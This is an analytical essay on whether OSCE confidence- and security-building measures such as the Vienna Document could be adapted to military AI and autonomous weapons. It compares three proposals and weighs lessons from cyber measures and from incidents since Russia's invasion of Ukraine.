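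Nadibaidze would start with CSBMs under which states exchange information about their use of AI in weapons. She would then add a declaration or a manual of best practices that commits states to human control and gives the term a common definition. States could add this text to the Vienna Document or draft it in a new OSCE working group. She prefers this approach to a treaty because AI is not a single type of weapon, it has many civilian uses, and Russia and Britain both opposed a binding ban. This approach would also avoid the argument over how to define a lethal autonomous weapon, which had slowed talks at the United Nations.

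A common definition of "human control" might only replace one argument with another. The three governments could agree on the phrase partly because each was free to interpret it, and a definition would take that freedom away. Nadibaidze calls the declaration "a realistic achievement", but her account of the governments' differences suggests that it would have been hard to negotiate even before the invasion.

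The second proposal is Marina Favaro's *Strengthening the OSCE's Role in Strategic Stability* (2022), a memo for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that followed a private workshop with experts and officials. Favaro argues that CBMs can prepare the way for treaties, support them or partly replace them. Treaties take years to negotiate and may be out of date by the time they are finished, and AI is harder to count and monitor than missiles. She calls modernising the Vienna Document "the obvious place to start".

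Under Favaro's plan, states would voluntarily exchange information about how their autonomous systems choose targets and decide to attack, and about whether a person can override them. They would distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an attack, and a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can stop it. They would also be more open about parts of their command and control, and the relevant states would open extra crisis channels for cases where new technology could escalate a conflict quickly. Favaro also asks whether AI-enabled systems could carry something like a nutritional label, but does not develop the idea.

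She blames a lack of political will, and Russian obstruction in particular, for the state of arms control at the OSCE. She would therefore work with like-minded states first, until Russia engages differently. This is hard to combine with modernising the Vienna Document, because Russia can block changes to it. In practice, the like-minded states would have to run their exchange separately from the document. They might work out useful forms and definitions, but the states most likely to misread each other would not be taking part.

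A government with an armed autonomous vehicle would do something different under each of the three proposals. Under Nadibaidze's declaration, it would promise that a human controls the use of force. Under Favaro's exchange, it would tell other governments whether an operator has to approve each attack or can only call it off. Under Miotto's measures, it would explain how the vehicle fits its plans and perhaps show it driving. A worried neighbour would learn the most about the weapon from Favaro's exchange, but Miotto expects rivals to keep that kind of detail secret.

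The proposals also differ on who needs to take part. Nadibaidze's needs Russia and the United States, since she sees settling their misunderstandings as a key step, and she chooses the OSCE over NATO or the European Union because both countries belong to it. Favaro's can begin without Russia. Miotto's doesn't need any particular state, and he extends each of his recommendations to countries outside the OSCE, which could include China.

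### What the OSCE has discussed

OSCE bodies have discussed military AI since at least 2019. That year the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments and cannot bind governments, urged participating States to support negotiations on a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In the Forum for Security Co-operation, the European Union made statements on new technologies in September 2020 and on "new generation warfare" in May 2021. According to Miotto, formal debates in those years covered whether states should update the Vienna Document and other arms control agreements to take account of military AI.

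He writes that neither body had held such discussions recently. The Forum did return to the wider subject after the invasion. The OSCE's *1099th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* lists a session on the responsible military use of new and emerging technologies, with talks by two security researchers and a Portuguese international lawyer. The same agenda has two items on the war, one referring to it as Russia's "war of aggression" and the other as a "special military operation".

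Switzerland, which chairs the OSCE in 2026, made anticipating new technologies one of its priorities. Its conference in Geneva in May drew more than 200 people from 50 participating States. According to the Swiss OSCE Chairpersonship's *Anticipating Technologies* (2026), the panel on AI discussed its use in early warning and conflict analysis, not in weapons. The conference's recommendations included a "coherent OSCE approach" to emerging technologies.

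Parliamentarians have addressed military AI more directly. In *Intervention of the OSCE PA Special Representative on Artificial Intelligence*, Federica Onori (2026) told the Assembly in February that AI already affects targeting and military decisions. Onori called for human oversight and political accountability but proposed no specific measure.

As of early December 2026, the participating States had adopted no CSBM for military AI. The closest thing to a new start came on 4 December, when ministers met in Lugano. EconoTimes' *Switzerland, United Kingdom and Norway Ask OSCE Forum to Map Politico-Military Risks* (2026) reports that the three countries asked the Forum to map emerging military risks, develop practical voluntary measures and report its proposals during 2027. Their joint statement lists emerging technologies and airspace violations among the subjects for further talks, so a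 measure for stray drones would fit. But the statement is only a request, and any other participating State could block the result.

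## How far does the comparison hold?

### What an outsider can see

The Vienna Document mostly covers things that inspectors can count. An inspector at a barracks can tell forty tanks from sixty, and the number will probably be much the same a month later. But new software can let a drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks. In the CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre warn that as military strength comes to depend more on software, governments may find it harder to judge how strong a rival is. They add that AI could instead make this easier, because it helps intelligence services analyse what they collect. That would help most with what sensors can detect, such as a hidden tank battalion, and much less with a changed rule for opening fire.

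Cyber forces raise the same difficulty. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil 2025), a study for the think tank interface, gives further reasons why states don't inspect each other's cyber forces. There is no agreed definition of a cyberweapon, and defenders use many of the same tools as attackers. Inspectors would also need access to national computer systems, where they might learn of weaknesses. Pleil notes that states do admit international inspectors to nuclear plants, which are just as sensitive. But those inspectors can weigh and measure uranium, and there is no similar measure of how autonomous a weapon is.

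The Stockholm inspectors' job was to find out whether an exercise was a cover for an attack, and they had no right to enter vehicles. An army planning a surprise attack with autonomous vehicles would still have to move fuel, ammunition and troops, so inspectors could look for much the same signs as before. The objection that inspectors cannot see inside the machines is much stronger for the accidents that worry Horowitz and Scharre, in which a single machine opens fire without being ordered to.

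Rules for outward behaviour are only a partial answer, because a patrol boat's good record is evidence only about the software it was running at the time. If the owner installs a new version, the other navy may not know. Demonstrations have a similar weakness. According to the OSCE, the 2011 edition of the Vienna Document lets states hold them before they formally deploy a weapon, which saves money, but the army may replace the software before the weapon reaches its units.

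The Vienna Document does not clearly require a state to report a software update. A state must demonstrate a "new type" of major weapon, and a tank already in service would hardly become a new type because its software changed. The yearly data exchange covers new "types or versions", so a government could choose to call the updated tank a new version. But the form for a new tank has entries for features such as its gun, weight, night vision, extra armour and ability to float, and none for software, so the government could fill it in truthfully without mentioning that the tank now finds its own targets.

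States could easily narrow this gap on paper. They already answer a yes-or-no question about night vision, and they could add one about whether the weapon can fire without an operator's approval. They could also agree to treat a weapon as a new version if its answer changes. Nobody could check the answer by looking at the tank, but a government that had answered falsely would be badly embarrassed if an accident revealed the truth.

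### The record between adversaries

Nadja Douglas, of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), studied what happened to the OSCE's military measures after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. For *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* (SWP, 2025), she interviewed military advisers from national delegations and ministries, OSCE staff and independent experts. She also used AI to help analyse OSCE documents and the questionnaires states fill in each year on the control of their armed forces.

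In January 2022, a month before it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended inspections under the Vienna Document, citing the Covid-19 pandemic. Other states could then no longer inspect the Russian troops gathering near Ukraine. In February Ukraine used the 48-hour procedure to ask what the troops were doing, and its foreign minister said Russia had not replied.

After Russia invaded, Ukraine announced that it would stop reporting on its forces. Other states then stopped sending their information to Russia and to Belarus, which had helped Russia attack. Graef (2025) writes in *From crisis to strategy*, a European Leadership Network brief, that both Russia and Ukraine have dropped out of the annual exchange of military information.

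Douglas finds that the participating States now fall into three groups. A large majority still carry out the measures reliably. Some states, mainly NATO members bordering Russia, comply formally but withhold sensitive information from certain other states. The rest answer selectively or not at all.

Away from the war, inspections, visits to check declared forces and joint training inspections still take place every week, with little public attention. Since 2024, states have been able to file their data through a digital system that displays it visually. Douglas's interviewees said that mistakes now stand out sooner and states have become more careful about what they report.

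Many of these interviewees run the measures as their job, so they have reason to think well of them. Douglas reports less enthusiasm at the political level, where officials often regard the measures as "fair-weather instruments" or relics. Weekly inspections are also weak evidence that the system works between enemies if most of them take place between states that don't fear each other.

The obvious criticism is that the Vienna Document failed when Europe needed it. Douglas replies that none of the OSCE's rules on CSBMs and arms control were designed to prevent a war of aggression. That is a fair defence, since a government that has decided to attack is not acting on a misunderstanding that better information could correct. But it is only a partial defence, because the measures were at least meant to make a build-up for an attack harder to disguise, and in 2022 the state under suspicion could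 stop the inspections. Its refusal was a warning, though other governments could already see the troops.

Accidents since the invasion are a better test, because CBMs are meant to deal with accidents. In September 2022 a Russian fighter reportedly fired two missiles at an unarmed British surveillance aircraft over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a malfunction. According to Graef, intercepted communications suggest that the pilot fired on purpose after an ambiguous command from the ground. In March 2023 another Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone near Crimea and then hit its propeller. The US Air Force brought the drone down in the sea.

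The first of these incidents closely resembles the problem that autonomous weapons would create, because Britain had to work out whether anyone in Moscow had ordered the shot. Yet Graef writes that states have not used the Vienna Document's risk reduction chapter since March 2022, and that they handle such incidents bilaterally, if at all.

This is a problem for Miotto's proposal, which takes its procedure for stray drones from that chapter. He bases his demonstrations on the chapter on military contacts, which Graef says has been little used in recent years. Miotto is right that these provisions have received too little attention, but one reason may be that governments don't find them useful in a confrontation.

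Graef's account also gives some grounds for hope. Western governments have limited contact with Russia and Belarus under a policy of "no business as usual", and they could relax it. In an earlier crisis, after Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the CSCE's Madrid meeting stalled and then adjourned for most of 1982. Neutral states drafted a compromise, and in 1983 the meeting agreed to hold the Stockholm conference, which produced the first compulsory confidence-building measures. Rules for military AI could likewise follow a period of poor relations, though the two blocs of 1983 were not emerging from a large war in Europe.

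Former enemies have also made such measures work after a settlement. Since 1996, Croatia, Serbia, Montenegro and Bosnia and Herzegovina have carried out an arms control agreement that grew out of the Dayton peace accords. The OSCE monitored it for many years, and the parties now run it themselves. SWP suggests that Armenia and Azerbaijan could set up a regional arrangement after a peace agreement. Such neighbours might be the best candidates for a first exchange of information on armed drones, since they have reason to fear each other's drones and would not need the consent of all 57 OSCE states.

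### The cyber measures as a precedent

The OSCE's cyber measures look like a closer model, because they too deal with software that outsiders cannot see. Miotto calls them a success, but Horowitz and Scharre, writing in 2021, saw little progress on cyber norms. They blamed disagreement over basic definitions and some countries' reluctance to accept limits on their behaviour. They also doubted that the United States, China and Russia had clearly shared interests in cyberspace. Both judgements can be right, because states can adopt voluntary measures without accepting any restraint.

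Neither shows how much states use the measures. Pleil looked for evidence of this in documents and expert interviews. The third measure, which provides for consultations when one state suspects another of a cyberattack, matters most for avoiding escalation. Germany and Switzerland led work on its procedures, and diplomats practised them in tabletop exercises in 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025, no state had used the measure in a real case. Pleil still rates it as "widely implemented" because of the exercises. That rating is generous, since the measure is meant for emergencies.

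Other ratings also need some care in reading. The measure encouraging modern cybercrime laws scores well because nearly all participating States have such laws, but Pleil points out that States did not pass them to carry out the measure. The exchange of national views on threats gets a lower rating. States post routine advisories on an OSCE platform and meet four times a year, but only some regularly use the secure network that can carry more sensitive reports.

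The talks have at least survived the war. In SWP's July podcast *Keeping the Lights On* (2026), Douglas says that Russia still takes part in the OSCE's working group on cyber security, one of the last places where such an exchange is possible. The group regards itself as a technical body and does not discuss who carried out an attack. This probably helps keep Russia involved, but it also excludes what a victim most wants to know. Douglas also thinks that states could not adopt the sixteen measures today, which is a reason to agree on AI measures when relations allow it, even if nobody needs them yet.

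Alexandra Paulus, who leads SWP's research on cyber security, is more pessimistic. She says on the podcast that CBMs play no role in the documents she studies, such as national cyber strategies and statements blaming another country for an attack. She admits that success would be hard to see from outside, because military planners won't reveal what they would have done without a contact point to call. But she also describes an attack in December 2025 in which Russian actors came close to cutting off part of Poland's energy supply in cold weather. Seven months later she knew of no diplomatic response, so a serious incident between two participating States apparently did not lead even to a public request for consultations.

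The OSCE has kept working on the measures. Douglas, Hemmelskamp and Muschick (2026), in *Multilateral Cooperation and Confidence-Building in Cyberspace*, an SWP study from September, call the OSCE a "laboratory" for co-operative cybersecurity. In early October the OSCE brought national contact points to Switzerland for a study visit, according to Virtual Routes (2026), a cybersecurity organisation that took part. On 23 November one of the OSCE's directors briefed the working group on AI and cybersecurity. These activities keep officials in touch, which has some value in a crisis, but they are still preparation.

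The record supports the research Miotto uses, which predicts that rivals will share doctrines but will not demonstrate their cyber capabilities. Paulus also thinks that sharing strategies and contact points works well but sharing information about weapons does not. Military AI falls between tanks, which are just as effective after a state declares them, and software flaws, which a state must keep secret to exploit. An army can safely announce that it has bought autonomous vehicles, but not which kinds of camouflage work against them.

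Experience with cyber measures also gives reason to doubt the value of sharing budgets, which Miotto wants states to do. Pleil considers cyber spending a poor guide to a state's intentions, because the same software can serve attack, defence and civilian uses. The kinds of specialists a state hires and the units it sets up may reveal more. Both points probably apply to AI as well.

Military drones are usually easier to trace than cyberattacks. The victim of a cyberattack often cannot tell who did it, and the attacker may have planted false clues. A drone that crosses a border usually leaves a radar track or wreckage, which gives the neighbouring state a better idea of whom to contact. If the other state responds, contact points could therefore be more useful for autonomous weapons than they have been for cyberattacks.

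### India, China and the United States

Agreements between rivals in Asia have had mixed results. India and China have several CBMs for their disputed Himalayan border, but these did not prevent deadly fighting there in 2020. However, the CNAS report notes that both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and that this probably limited the number of deaths.

The United States and China agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, and the Chinese pilot died. In 2014 the two countries added understandings on giving notice of major military activities and on safe conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The talks resumed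 only in 2024.

In all these cases, talks and inspections stopped when one government wanted to show its anger or hide something. The rule against firearms held up better, perhaps because it did not depend on the other government responding. This favours the rules of conduct that Horowitz and Scharre propose over exchanges of information. If a navy programmes its boats never to fire first, they will follow that rule even if the two governments stop talking. But the navy can remove the rule just as easily, whereas the Indian and Chinese armies had years to get used to theirs.

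### Who is in the room

China is neither a participating State of the OSCE nor one of its Asian partners, which are Afghanistan, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Thailand (OSCE, 2026). Even a perfect AI version of the Vienna Document would not apply to a drone in the South China Sea. A regional agreement can still be useful without China, because drones also stray across European borders. But it could do little about the rivalry between the United States and China, which is a main concern of many people who write about military AI.

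States outside the region could copy the measures, as Miotto suggests, and something similar has happened with cyber security. Pleil lists later sets of cyber CBMs at the Organization of American States, the ASEAN Regional Forum in Asia, the United Nations and the West African group ECOWAS. China belongs to the UN and the ASEAN forum. But ten years passed between the first OSCE cyber measures and those of the UN, and military AI is developing too quickly for a delay that long. The ASEAN forum also works by consensus, which Horowitz and Scharre say makes it hard to turn its discussions into policy on disputed questions.

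Russia can make even a discussion difficult inside the OSCE. When Spain took over the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation in January 2025, it planned a session on the responsible military use of emerging technologies. Graef reports that Russia objected, arguing that the subject belonged in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The session still reached the Forum's agenda, but new measures would need Russia's agreement. States have proposed more than a hundred amendments to the Vienna Document since 2011 and adopted four, all minor.

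Private companies are missing too, though they build much of the technology. Their absence need not matter for weapons such as tanks, because the army that buys a tank reports it and the maker can't change it from a distance after delivery. But the supplier of an AI model may keep updating it for years, and the army may not fully understand what each update does, which could leave the government unable to tell its neighbours what has changed. The government could deal with part of this problem by requiring suppliers, in their contracts, to report any update that affects how a weapon chooses targets or opens fire.

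Sofia Romansky, a researcher on military AI, looks to a different model, the European Union's AI Act, which places duties directly on companies, including foreign ones that sell in the EU. The act sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses. For high-risk systems, companies must manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Unlike the Vienna Document, the act also covers updates. If a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, the system must be assessed again for compliance.

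That rule would be useful to borrow, and sorting systems by risk would help states decide which weapons to discuss first. But the EU's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so governments would have to write a military version themselves. They would also lack the act's means of enforcement, since no authority could fine the Russian or Chinese army as the EU can fine a company that breaks the law. The act also was not written to reassure rivals. Companies give their technical records to European regulators, and military officials in other countries would not see them.
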